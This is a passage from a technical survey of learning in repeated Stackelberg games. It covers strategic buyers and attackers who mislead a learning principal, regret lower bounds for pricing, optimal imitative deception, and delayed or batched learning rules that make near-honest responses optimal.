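| Errors made by $h$ | 20% | 90% |
| Errors made by $h'$ | 5% | 25% |

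Once senders have adapted, $h$ is the better filter, with 20% errors against 25%. A learner who almost always uses $h$ therefore has almost no Stackelberg regret. Its ordinary regret is 0.15 a round, because $h'$ would have made only 5% errors on the emails that arrived. A learner who almost always uses $h'$ has almost no ordinary regret but a Stackelberg regret of 0.05 a round. No learner can keep both low in this example. (Ordinary regret here holds fixed the emails themselves. In the pricing example, it holds fixed which prices the buyer would accept in each round.)

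There is an important exception. If the agent's best response to any action is also the worst response for the principal, then low ordinary regret guarantees low Stackelberg regret. Chen and colleagues prove this for myopic agents, but the argument also works for patient ones. Let $x^*$ be the principal's best fixed action against an honest agent, and $R$ its ordinary regret. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x^*,y_t)-R\;\ge\;T\,u(x^*,\mathrm{br}(x^*))-R$$

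The first step is the definition of ordinary regret. The second holds because no response to $x^*$ is worse for the principal than the agent's best response. The patrol game has this property because the defender's payoff is 1 minus the attacker's gain. The defender who wrongly guards B two-thirds of the time earns 1/3 a round while the attacker keeps hitting A. Always guarding A would have earned 1 a round, so this defender has a large ordinary regret, and a no-regret algorithm would have moved toward guarding A. Pricing is different because a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The buyer can therefore hurt the seller by giving up some of its own surplus, and the seller's past revenue does not show which prices the buyer could afford.

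The model of Haghtalab and colleagues assumes an announced rule and an agent that plans perfectly. Stackelberg regret also relies on a fixed action being a high enough standard, which is not always true. Vanunts and Drutsa find that when a seller knows the distribution of the buyer's value and the two sides discount equally, no changing price earns more than the best constant one. If one side is more patient, a changing price can earn more, so a seller with no Stackelberg regret might still be able to improve.

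### The assumptions that fail

Standard learning guarantees, and the algorithms behind them, rely on assumptions that are reasonable for myopic agents but can fail for patient ones:

- Each response is an honest sample from a fixed best-response function. A buyer with $w$ = 0.8 breaks this assumption by refusing 0.5.
- The principal can use an answer to rule out options for good. After one false refusal at 0.5, a seller using binary search never reaches 0.8.
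- Past responses predict future ones. A buyer who has refused everything above 0.05 for a thousand rounds would accept 0.75 in the last round, when it has nothing left to gain by refusing.
- The best action in hindsight is a fair benchmark. A price of 0.05 was best in hindsight only because the buyer expected the seller to learn.

### A lower bound for every seller

A better measure only makes the loss visible, and Amin and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. For any pricing rule and any positive discount weights $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$ that are at most 1 and sum to $T_\gamma$, there is a buyer value $w$ between 0 and 1 for which the seller's Stackelberg regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$.

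The proof begins by turning the repeated game into a single sale. For each possible value $b$, let $p_t(b)$ and $a_t(b)$ be the prices and decisions that result when a buyer with that value follows its best plan. In the single sale, the buyer reports a value $b$. The seller picks a round $t$ with probability $\gamma_t/T_\gamma$ and repeats what happened in that round, selling at $p_t(b)$ if $a_t(b)=1$ and not selling otherwise. A buyer whose true value is $w$ and who reports $b$ can expect a surplus of

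$$\frac{1}{T_\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t\,a_t(b)\,\big(w-p_t(b)\big)\Big]$$

This is what the buyer would earn in the repeated game by copying the plan of a buyer with value $b$, divided by $T_\gamma$.

The single sale is *incentive compatible*, meaning the buyer cannot gain by reporting a false value. In the repeated game, a buyer with value $w$ could have copied the plan of a buyer with any other value, so its own best plan must be worth at least as much to it. That plan may include lies about individual prices, but the single sale already includes those lies, so the buyer has no reason to misreport its value as well. The buyer also never expects to lose by taking part, because it could have refused every price.

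Now let $q(b)$ be the probability of a sale after a report of $b$, and $r(b)$ the seller's expected revenue. Against a buyer with value $w$, the seller's loss is $L(w)=w-r(w)$. For any $b$ below $w$,

$$L(w)\;\ge\;q(w)\,w-r(w)\;\ge\;q(b)\,w-r(b)\;\ge\;(w-b)\,\frac{r(b)}{b}$$

The first step holds because a probability is at most 1, and the second because of incentive compatibility. The third holds because a buyer with value $b$ never expects to lose, so $r(b)$ is at most $b\,q(b)$. Therefore, if the seller earns a lot from a buyer with value $b$, it must leave a large surplus to a buyer with value $w$, who could report $b$ instead.

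Amin and colleagues apply this to $b$ = 1/4 and $w$ = 1/2. If the loss at 1/2 is at least 1/6, the seller has already lost more than 1/12. Otherwise, the inequality implies that the seller earns less than two-thirds of the value from a buyer worth 1/4, so it loses more than a third of 1/4, which is 1/12. (They state the one-round bound as 1/10, but their proof gives 1/12, which is the figure in the final theorem.)

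It remains to return to the repeated game, where the seller does not discount. Writing $a_t$ and $p_t$ for the play of a buyer with value $w$, the difference between the seller's regret and $T_\gamma L(w)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\gamma_t)(w-a_tp_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t(w-p_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t\,a_t(w-p_t)\Big]$$

The right side is the buyer's surplus without discounting minus its surplus with discounting. If the buyer never pays more than $w$, this difference is not negative. A buyer may overpay in one round to get lower prices later, but only if the discounted later gains at least cover the discounted overpayment. Removing the discounts increases the later gains by a larger factor than it increases the earlier overpayment, so the difference still cannot be negative. The seller's regret is therefore at least $T_\gamma L(w)$, which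 is at least $T_\gamma/12$ for one of the two values.

### How large the unavoidable loss is

The constant 1/12 is much lower than it needs to be. Using $b$ = 1/2 and $w$ = 1 in the same inequality shows that the losses at these two values add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. Bergemann and Schlag showed in 2008 that the exact one-round figure is $1/e$, or about 0.37, when values can be as high as 1. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof for values with a positive minimum, and *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) derives the same figure when the lowest possible value is small compared with the highest.

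The proof draws the buyer's value at random so that it is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every price $p$ between $1/e$ and 1. Every price in that range then earns an average of $1/e$, and no other incentive-compatible sale earns more. The buyer's average value is $2/e$, so the average loss is at least $1/e$, and at least one value must give a loss that large. Using this figure in the last step of the proof by Amin and colleagues raises the bound for the repeated game from $T_\gamma/12$ to $T_\gamma/e$.

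If the buyer does not discount at all, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$ and the seller's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, whatever learning rule it uses. The seller can guarantee a regret of at most $T/e$ without learning anything, by drawing one price $p$ between $1/e$ and 1 with probability density $1/p$ and charging it in every round. The buyer can't influence the price, so it answers honestly. This guarantee matches the lower bound, so no rule that adapts to the buyer's answers has a better worst case.

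More generally, a no-regret pricing rule can exist only if $T_\gamma$ grows more slowly than $T$. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 rounds, so the unavoidable loss is 8.3 by the original bound and 37 by the sharper one, whether the game lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. Some of the pricing rules in a later section come close to this limit. For γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 rounds, the horizon is about 63,200, and the unavoidable loss is at least 5,270 by the original bound and 23,250 by the sharper one.

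The bound applies to the value of $w$ that is worst for the seller's pricing rule, and that value differs from rule to rule. A seller who always charges 0.8 loses nothing to a buyer with $w$ = 0.8 but sells nothing to a buyer with $w$ = 0.79. The proof depends on the structure of a sale, so it does not carry over to every Stackelberg game. In the patrol game, low ordinary regret protects the defender even when the attacker does not discount. The bound also assumes that the buyer can lie as often as it likes, while *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) derives separate lower bounds for an agent with a limited manipulation budget.

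The bound also does not prevent the seller from finding out $w$. Amin and colleagues describe a seller who draws a new price at random between 0 and 1 each round and ignores the answers. The buyer has no reason to lie, so after 100 rounds the highest accepted price and the lowest refused one are typically about 0.02 apart. However, this seller earns only 0.32 a round on average from a buyer with $w$ = 0.8. If the seller had planned to raise its revenue by charging what it learned, a patient buyer would have known this from the announced rule and answered differently from the start.

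## What a fully patient agent can achieve

When γ is close to 1, an agent hardly notices what it loses while the principal is learning. Suppose the principal learns for $N$ rounds and then repeats the action it has settled on for the rest of a very long game. If lying costs the agent ℓ in each learning round and earns it an extra $g$ in every later round, the lie pays when

$$(1-\gamma^{N})\,\ell<\gamma^{N}g$$

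With $N$ = 100, a loss of 1 per round in the learning phase and a gain of 0.5 per round afterwards, this requires γ above about 0.996. As γ approaches 1, the left side shrinks to zero, so any lie with a lasting benefit eventually becomes worthwhile, however large the losses in the learning phase.

The agent's problem is then much simpler than finding the best path through a tree of prices. It chooses a type to imitate and gives that type's best response in every round. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, call this imitative deception and consider it the simplest and most natural way for an agent to deceive. The principal cannot detect the lie from the record, just as it could not detect the buyer who imitated one with a value of 0.125.

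### A game with two actions each

In this game the principal chooses Up or Down and the agent answers Left or Right. The principal's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the principal plays Up with probability $q$, the agent gets $q$ from Left and $1-q$ from Right. An honest agent therefore answers Right as long as $q$ is at most 1/2. The principal earns $3+q$ when the agent answers Right and only $1+q$ when it answers Left, so a principal who knows the agent's payoffs plays Up with probability 1/2, the highest $q$ at which the agent still answers Right. The principal then earns 3.5 and the agent gets 0.5.

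Now suppose the principal has to learn the agent's payoffs, and the agent plays Left whatever the principal does. The principal concludes that the agent always prefers Left, so it plays Up, its best action against such an agent. This gives the principal 2 and the agent 1, which doubles the agent's payoff. The agent also no longer sacrifices any payoff to maintain the deception, because Left is its best response to Up under its true payoffs.

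The agent does not need much patience if the principal reacts quickly. Suppose the principal starts by playing Up with probability 0.4 and switches to Up for good after a single answer of Left. An honest agent answers Right and gets 0.6 a round. One answer of Left costs it 0.2, because Left pays only 0.4 in that round, but it then gets 1 in every later round instead of 0.6. The lie pays if

$$0.2<\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times 0.4,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \gamma>\tfrac13$$

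Before the lie the principal was earning 3.4 a round, and afterwards it earns 2.

### Which outcomes the agent can bring about

Always answering Left is only one possible lie. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out every outcome that an agent can bring about by imitating some type. The answer depends on the principal's *maximin value*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the agent does:

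$$M=\max_{x}\min_{y}u(x,y)$$

An agent can lead the principal to choose $x$ and expect $y$ in response if and only if $u(x,y)\ge M$. Here $x$ may be a lottery over the principal's actions.

The condition is necessary because a principal that expected less than $M$ would switch to the action that guarantees $M$. It might also be sufficient, because the agent could answer $x$ with $y$ and every other action with the answer that is worst for the principal. No other action would then give the principal more than $M$, so it would settle on $x$. But there may be no payoffs for which an honest agent would answer this way, in which case a careful principal could detect the lie. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the agent can always find false payoffs that lead to the same outcome, and that a computer can construct them in time polynomial in the size of the game. To find the best lie, the agent takes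 each possible answer $y$, finds the $x$ that gives it the highest true payoff subject to $u(x,y)\ge M$, and compares the results.

In the game above, $M$ is 2, because Up gives the principal at least that much. The agent can therefore induce Up with the answer Left, or any mix with the answer Right. The best of these for the agent is Down with the answer Right, which gives the principal 3 and the agent 1. To get close to this payoff, the agent answers Right only when the probability of Up is at most 1%, and Left otherwise. The principal can then get 3.01 by playing Up 1% of the time, or at most 2 by playing it more often. It therefore plays Up 1% of the time, and the agent gets 0.99.

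The two lies give the agent almost the same payoff, but one lowers the principal's payoff by 1.5 a round and the other by only 0.49. The agent's interest therefore does not determine how badly the principal does. A principal facing a patient liar is guaranteed only its maximin value.

This guarantee can be very low. Birmpas and colleagues give an example that amounts to bargaining over a sum of 1. The principal demands a share $x$. If the agent accepts, it keeps $1-x$. If it refuses, the principal gets nothing and the agent gets α from elsewhere. With α = 0.01, the principal can demand 0.99 from an honest agent. But an agent that refuses every demand above 0.01 behaves as if α were 0.99, so the principal ends up with 0.01 and the agent with 0.99. The buyer that accepts only very low prices misleads the principal in the same way.

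### Why a defender may learn nothing useful

The structure of security games makes the best lie easy to identify. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who spreads guards over several targets and learns the attacker's payoffs from its responses. In the paper's example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. Both get 0 from a failed attack.

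| | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's payoff from hitting A | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Attacker who pretends A is worth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The false payoff of 1 makes the game look zero-sum, as if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender responds with its maximin strategy, which minimizes the harm from the worst possible attack. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in every security game, some best lie for the attacker leads the defender to its maximin strategy. If that strategy leaves every target partly guarded, every best lie leads to it. The defender could have worked out this strategy from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing by studying the attacker.

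The condition of Birmpas and colleagues explains why the attacker cannot do better than to induce the maximin strategy and hit the target it likes best. The attacker wants the target it hits to be guarded as little as possible. But the defender has to expect at least $M$ from an attack there, and its payoff rises with protection, so the protection of that target cannot fall below a certain level. The maximin strategy already holds every target at its minimum, or slightly above it for targets that would be safe enough with no guard.

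This result is consistent with the earlier patrol game because it covers only an attacker that keeps up its imitation. In that game, the attacker hit B once to persuade the defender that B was the better target, then went back to hitting A. The defender guarded B two-thirds of the time because it expected further attacks there, and it did not react to the unexpected losses at A, so the attacker earned 2/3 a round. An attacker that keeps up the imitation has to keep attacking B and earns only 1/6 a round. The result implies that such an attacker should gain nothing from imitation, because the defender's payoff is 1 minus the attacker's gain and honest play already leaves the defender with its maximin value of 2/3. Gan, Guo and colleagues deliberately rule out such a switch. They assume that an attacker who changed its behaviour would alert the defender, and they do not analyse what would happen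 next.

### A principal that expects lies

All these lies work because the principal treats the payoffs it has learned as true and plays the best action against them. It could instead announce a *policy*, a list of what it will do for each type the agent might appear to be, and choose that list taking into account that the agent may lie.

Suppose the defender of A and B knows that the attacker values A at either 3 or 1. If it learns the value is 3, it guards the targets as before. If it learns the value is 1, it guards A half the time but B only 49% of the time, so an attacker who values the targets equally would strictly prefer B. An attacker who values A at 3 would then have to attack B to pretend that it values A at 1, which would earn it 0.51 a round instead of the 0.75 it gets from honesty. This removes its reason to lie, and the defender loses only 0.01 more a round when the attacker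 does value A at 1. The defender should not also reduce B's protection when it learns the value is 3. Lowering it from 25% to 24% would make B the better target for that attacker, and the defender would lose 0.76 a round instead of 0.25.

The small adjustment also depends on there being only two types. If the attacker could imitate someone who values A at 1.01, the defender would guard A just over half the time and expect an attack on A, and the attacker would earn 1.49. For any finite list of types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding the best policy in a security game. After shifting the payoffs so that none is negative, they divide the defender's payoff against each type by what it would have earned from an honest attacker of that type. They score a policy by its *efficiency*, which is the lowest of these fractions. The worst-case payoff would be a poor score,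 because no policy can earn more than $M$ against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's. The policy their method finds makes honesty the best choice for every type.

When the list of types is unlimited or unknown, one suggestion is to randomize which target the defender steers the attacker towards. An honest attacker is typically indifferent between several targets, and the defender can steer it towards any of them by changing the protection very slightly. The defender would normally choose the target that suits it best, but under this rule it chooses at random, with a bias towards targets where an attack would hurt it less. An honest attacker loses nothing, but a liar may have to attack a target it does not want. In the example with A and B, the profit from pretending that A is worth 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the attacker still has a motive to lie, but a weaker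 one.

In simulations with 100 randomly generated attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss became large once Gan, Guo and colleagues added a type whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's, because this was the ideal type for the others to imitate. A designer should therefore focus more on which types an agent could plausibly claim to be than on which types are likely to be real.

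In general Stackelberg games, good policies are much harder to find. Gan, Xu and colleagues assume that the principal knows how likely each type is and wants the highest average payoff. They prove that even approximating the best policy is computationally intractable in the worst case. The problem becomes tractable if the principal may randomise over what it does for each type and considers only policies that make honesty optimal for the agent. In one of their examples, a principal that ignores deception gets almost nothing, but it could get half of the maximum by playing the same action whatever it learns.

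Albert and colleagues also judge the principal by its average payoff over the agent's possible types. They find that learning raises this average even when the agent can lie in any way it likes. They show that the improvement does not come only from the principal's power to commit.

A lie can even help the principal. Gan, Xu and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest agent always defects, so both get −2. In their version, the agent pretends that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to it, and the principal then cooperates. This works only if the principal cannot randomise. A principal that can randomise would cooperate only half the time, which is enough to make the pretended type cooperate, and the agent would get −2 again. Against such a principal, the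 agent does better by pretending that mutual cooperation is worth 0.01. The principal then has to cooperate about 99% of the time, and both players get close to −1. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* contains another case, in which the agent's manipulation partly corrects a bias in the principal's estimates.

### Agents that do not know the principal's payoffs

To compute $M$ and choose the best type to imitate, the agent has to know what the principal wants. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that keeping its payoffs private gives the principal only limited protection, because the agent can learn about them by experimenting with false payoffs of its own. For example, an agent that pretends always to prefer Left sees the principal choose its best action against Left. By changing the pretence step by step,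 the agent can gather enough comparisons to find its best lie. The number of experiments and the computing time both grow only polynomially with the size of the description of the principal's payoffs.

Chen, Deng and colleagues have in mind online platforms, where one person can easily open many accounts. Their method needs a principal that plays its best action against each new set of false payoffs and never notices that they come from the same agent. A patrol that faces a single known group of poachers would be harder to probe this way.

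In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Yu and Chen (2024) study a principal that runs a version of EXP3 or UCB on its own noisy payoffs instead of learning the agent's type. The agent therefore only needs to make the action it wants the principal to take look profitable. It picks the outcome it wants, plays its part when the principal takes the matching action, and responds to every other action in the way that hurts the principal most. In one of their examples, the agent gives up 0.05 whenever the principal tries the action that would have been best against an honest agent. The principal learns to avoid that action, and the agent's payoff rises from 0.1 to 1. In simulated games with five actions per player, the best manipulation earned the agent about 0.22 more per round than honest responses did. An agent that had to learn both players' payoffs from noisy observations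 gained about 0.3 over an honest learner.

Yu and Chen also hold that an agent that sees only its own payoffs can do no better than respond myopically. They infer this from the agent's ignorance but do not prove it. The work of Chen, Deng and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it, because the principal's choices reveal something about the principal's payoffs. Sometimes the agent needs very little information, as when a buyer holds out for a low price knowing only that sellers prefer high ones.

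### When the agent effectively leads

The buyer who commits to a low threshold takes over the first-mover advantage. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves a general version of this result for simultaneous-move games without discounting. A player who knows the game and plans ahead can secure almost the payoff it would get by announcing its strategy first, whatever no-regret algorithm its opponent runs.

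In the proof, the planner slightly alters the mix it would have announced so that the intended reply beats all the learner's other actions by a fixed margin. This is possible if, for each of the learner's actions, no mix of its other actions always does at least as well. Each round in which the learner plays anything but the intended reply adds at least that margin to its expected regret, so a learner with low regret plays that reply in nearly every round.

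In the game with Up and Down, the agent doesn't have to lie. Up earns the principal 1 more than Down against either answer, so a principal with low ordinary regret has to play Up in almost every round. The agent honestly answers Left and gets 1, as much as its best lie would earn. The principal gets 2 instead of 3.5 because it ignores how its own choice affects the agent's answer.

How fast each side adapts can also decide who leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who scores people with a statistical model, and people who alter their data to get better scores. If the decision-maker keeps the same model for a long time, people adjust to it, and the decision-maker leads. If the decision-maker retrains the model much faster than people change their behaviour, people come to choose their data with the retraining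 in mind, and they lead. The paper cites a study of ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and return when fares have risen.

Following is not always bad for the decision-maker. In a simple linear-regression model, suppose a feature has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a true effect of 1 on the outcome, and people can shift it by up to 2 to raise their predicted outcome. The decision-maker's best response to a shift of $m$ is to give the feature a weight of $1/(1+m^2)$, so the shift raises people's predicted outcome by $m/(1+m^2)$.

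| | Shift | Weight on the feature | People's gain | Decision-maker's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, the weight on the feature is already fixed, so people shift as far as they can. When people lead, they hold back, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker rely less on the feature. Both sides prefer the outcome when people lead. However, the model treats the whole population as a single player. For any given weight, each individual would gain by shifting the full distance, so people have to coordinate to get the benefit, as the drivers did.

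### Learners that limit the agent's gain

A patient agent can earn at least the leader's payoff, and against some no-regret learners it can earn more. Deng and colleagues prove this for *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Common versions of EXP3 are mean-based. In a game based on their example, the planning agent chooses Top or Bottom and the learning principal chooses a, b or c. The agent's payoff is listed first.

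| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the agent had to announce a mix, it could earn at most 0. Instead, it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the principal plays a, which builds up a small lead but loses it within about five rounds of the agent's switch. The principal then moves to c, whose total is 0, and stays there because b has 500 rounds of losses to recover. The agent earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds, an average of 0.99 a round over the whole game.

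The principal's total is close to 0. No single action would have earned it more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds, so it has almost no ordinary regret. But in each of the 495 rounds when it played c, playing b would have earned it 1. Swap regret, a stricter measure, includes this kind of loss.

Deng and colleagues show why this standard limits the planner to the leader's payoff. Take the rounds in which the learner played a given action, and average the mixes that the planner used in them. If the learner could not have done much better by replacing that action with another, then the action was nearly a best reply to the average mix. The planner therefore earned about as much in those rounds as it would have by announcing that mix in advance, which is at most the leader's payoff. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because low ordinary regret then implies low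 swap regret, and it also applies when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

How much this limit protects the principal depends on the game. In the example with Up and Down, the agent's payoff as leader is 1, which is the most it can ever get, so the limit gives the principal no protection. Hartline adds that the planner's payoff may fall to the limit very slowly, and that games with private types or several stages need stronger conditions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) identifies one such condition, low *linear swap regret*, for a wider class of games. It shows that for any learner without this property, there is a game in which a planner can exceed the limit by a fixed amount per round. The guarantee can also fail when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which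 one player manipulates two learners jointly, even though each has no swap regret of its own.

These limits assume a planner that knows the learner's payoffs. A planner without that knowledge must first find out which strategy it would want to announce. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), this takes a polynomial number of rounds against a learner with no swap regret, but can take an exponential number against some mean-based learners. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain that a mean-based learner responds to the average of everything it has seen, so the planner needs many rounds to test a very different strategy. The planner can still improve through small changes, but it may settle on a strategy that is only locally best. A principal that chooses a learner with no swap regret over a mean-based one therefore limits what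 an informed agent can gain, but also makes it easier for an uninformed agent to reach that limit.

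## Delaying the principal's reaction so that near-honesty pays

The lies in the earlier sections benefit the agent because the principal acts on each response almost at once. When a seller uses binary search, a buyer with a value of 0.8 who refuses a price of 0.5 gives up 0.3 and starts to recover it in the next round. If the seller waited 70 rounds before acting on any answer, the refusal would still cost 0.3, but a buyer with γ = 0.9 could gain at most 0.006 from it. In Haghtalab and colleagues' general method based on such delays, the principal waits long enough that every response is close to the myopic best one, and learns with an algorithm that tolerates small errors.

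### The bound and its proof

A learning rule is *D-delayed* if its action in round $t$ depends only on what happened in rounds 1 to $t-D$. An agent's response in round $t$ can then affect the principal's actions only from round $t+D$ onwards. An ordinary rule, which reacts in the next round, has $D = 1$.

Against a D-delayed rule, every response in the agent's best plan is an ε-approximate best response with

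$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

For $D$ = 1, this is the ceiling of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on the gain from any lie. The proof for longer delays is also by contradiction. Suppose that the agent's best plan sometimes gives a response $y$ in round $t$ that earns less than the myopic best response $y^*$ by more than $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$. The agent could switch to the following plan when it reaches that point:

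1. In round $t$, it chooses $y^*$. This gains more than $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$.
2. In rounds $t+1$ to $t+D-1$, it gives the responses that it would have given if it had chosen $y$. The principal's actions in these rounds do not depend on round $t$, so the agent's payoffs are the same as before.
3. From round $t+D$ onwards, it responds in any way it likes. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so it loses at most 1 a round compared with the old plan. Seen from round $t$, this loss is worth at most

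$$\sum_{s=t+D}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,s-t}=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

The new plan therefore earns more than the old one, which cannot have been the best.

The published proof changes only the round-$t$ response in the agent's plan. However, a plan can prescribe different responses after $y^*$ than after $y$, so the agent has to copy its old responses in step 2 to keep its payoffs the same.

The argument assumes very little about the game. It holds even if the agent's payoffs change from round to round or the principal randomises. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that different agents can play in different rounds, as long as they all discount by γ. If payoffs lay between −B and B, the bound would be $2B$ times as large. Wu and colleagues use a delay in their model of reported types, and their principal achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

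The principal must keep its promise to wait. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party, called an information screen, that holds back the agent's responses for $D$ rounds so that the principal cannot react early.

### How long to wait

To reach a chosen ε, the principal needs $\gamma^D\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. With $T_\gamma=1/(1-\gamma)$, this is the same as

$$D\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

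Since $\ln(1/\gamma)$ is at least $1-\gamma$, a slightly longer and simpler delay is always enough:

$$D=\big\lceil\, T_\gamma\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)\,\big\rceil$$

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this gives 10 × ln 1000 = 69.1, so $D$ = 70. The exact minimum is 66.

| γ | Horizon $T_\gamma$ | $D$ for ε = 0.1 | $D$ for ε = 0.01 | $D$ for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 47 | 70 | 93 |
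| 0.99 | 100 | 691 | 922 | 1,152 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,211 | 11,513 | 13,816 |

Improving accuracy by making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3 horizons to the delay, but an agent with ten times the horizon requires more than ten times the delay. At γ = 0.999 the delay is longer than many games. No delay is enough for an agent that doesn't discount at all, which fits the lower bound for pricing.

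The recipe sets the delay for the largest gain a lie could bring, so a particular game may need a shorter one. In the patrol game with γ = 0.9, the attacker no longer benefits from its single misleading attack on B once the delay reaches 25 rounds. The recipe gives a delay of 37 rounds when ε is 0.25, the payoff the attacker loses by making that attack.

### What the principal still has to do

Let $R(T,\gamma)$ be the principal's Stackelberg regret against an agent that plans ahead with discount factor γ. Let $R^{\varepsilon}(T)$ be its regret against the most harmful agent that always gives ε-approximate best responses. For a D-delayed rule with $D$ as above,

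$$R(T,\gamma)\le R^{\varepsilon}(T)$$

The designer no longer has to work out the agent's plan, which would require solving a price tree or a harder problem. The designer only needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors and delayed information.

The agent may choose its errors to do as much harm as possible, so the principal can't count on them to average out like random noise. Errors that barely lower the agent's payoff can greatly lower the principal's. In the game with Up and Down, when the principal plays its best mix of half and half, the agent loses nothing by answering Left, but the principal's payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.5. If ε is 0.01, the principal can prevent this by playing Up 49.4% of the time. The agent would then lose 0.012 by answering Left, which is more than ε, so it has to answer Right, and the principal gets 3.494. A small safety margin like this is often enough, but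 the principal has to find the right place for it while the agent's responses near the boundary are unreliable.

Pricing is an easier case, because the buyer can mislead the seller only at prices within $\varepsilon$ of $w$. After a sale at $p$, the seller can therefore conclude that $w$ is at least $p-\varepsilon$.

### Building the delay

The simplest construction runs $D$ copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation. With $D = 70$, the first copy plays rounds 1, 71, 141 and so on, and learns only from those rounds. Each copy's latest information is 70 rounds old, so the combined rule is $D$-delayed. Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich described this construction in 2002.

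Each copy plays about $T/D$ rounds, so the total regret is at most $D$ times the regret of one copy over $T/D$ rounds. The regrets can be added because the best single action for the whole game cannot earn more in total than the best action for each copy's rounds. The increase in regret depends on the algorithm. If its regret is $\sqrt{T}$, the total is $D\sqrt{T/D}=\sqrt{DT}$, so a delay of 70 multiplies the regret by about 8.4. If its regret is close to constant, the factor is close to 70, because every copy learns the same thing from scratch.

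Another approach is to use a *B-batched* rule, which divides the game into batches of $B$ rounds and updates its plan only between batches. Batched algorithms are often easier to design and analyse, but batching alone does not remove the agent's reason to lie, because a response in the last round of a batch affects the next round.

Haghtalab and colleagues solve this with two copies of the batched rule that take alternate batches. If $B = 70$, the first copy plays rounds 1 to 70 and the second plays rounds 71 to 140. The first copy then plays rounds 141 to 210, using what it learned in rounds 1 to 70. Even a response in round 70 has no effect until round 141, so the combined rule is $B$-delayed. Each copy plays about half the game, and its regret is at most that of the original rule over the full game, so the total regret at most doubles.

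Conversely, any D-delayed rule is also D-batched, because in round $t$ it uses only responses up to round $t-D$, and these always come from batches of length $D$ that have already ended. Designing for delay and designing for batches are therefore the same problem, up to the factor of 2.

The greatest saving comes from what the principal does while it waits. Suppose that it is searching for the right action, and that each query costs up to 1 and halves its uncertainty, which starts at 1. Suppose also that playing its current best guess costs no more than the remaining uncertainty. In a game of 100,000 rounds, it needs 17 queries to bring the uncertainty below 1/100,000. Setting aside errors in the responses and the tiny losses after the search, a delay of 70 rounds has these costs:

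| Method | Greatest cost of the search |
|---|---|
| No delay, honest agent | 17 |
| 70 copies in rotation, each making 11 queries | 770 |
| Each query repeated for 70 rounds | 1,190 |
| Each query made once, followed by 69 rounds of the best guess | 155 |

In the last method, the queries add 17 to the loss and the guesses add at most 69 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 138. The principal ignores the agent's responses to its guesses, so the agent has no reason to lie in those rounds. The delay multiplies the loss from the guesses, which shrinks quickly, instead of the number of queries. As a result, $T_\gamma$ adds to the total loss instead of multiplying it.

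A real search also needs smaller errors as it goes on, and therefore longer delays. Suppose that ε starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and halves with each query. Each wait is then longer than the one before by $T_\gamma\ln 2$ rounds, but the loss per round halves, so the total cost of the guesses stays bounded:

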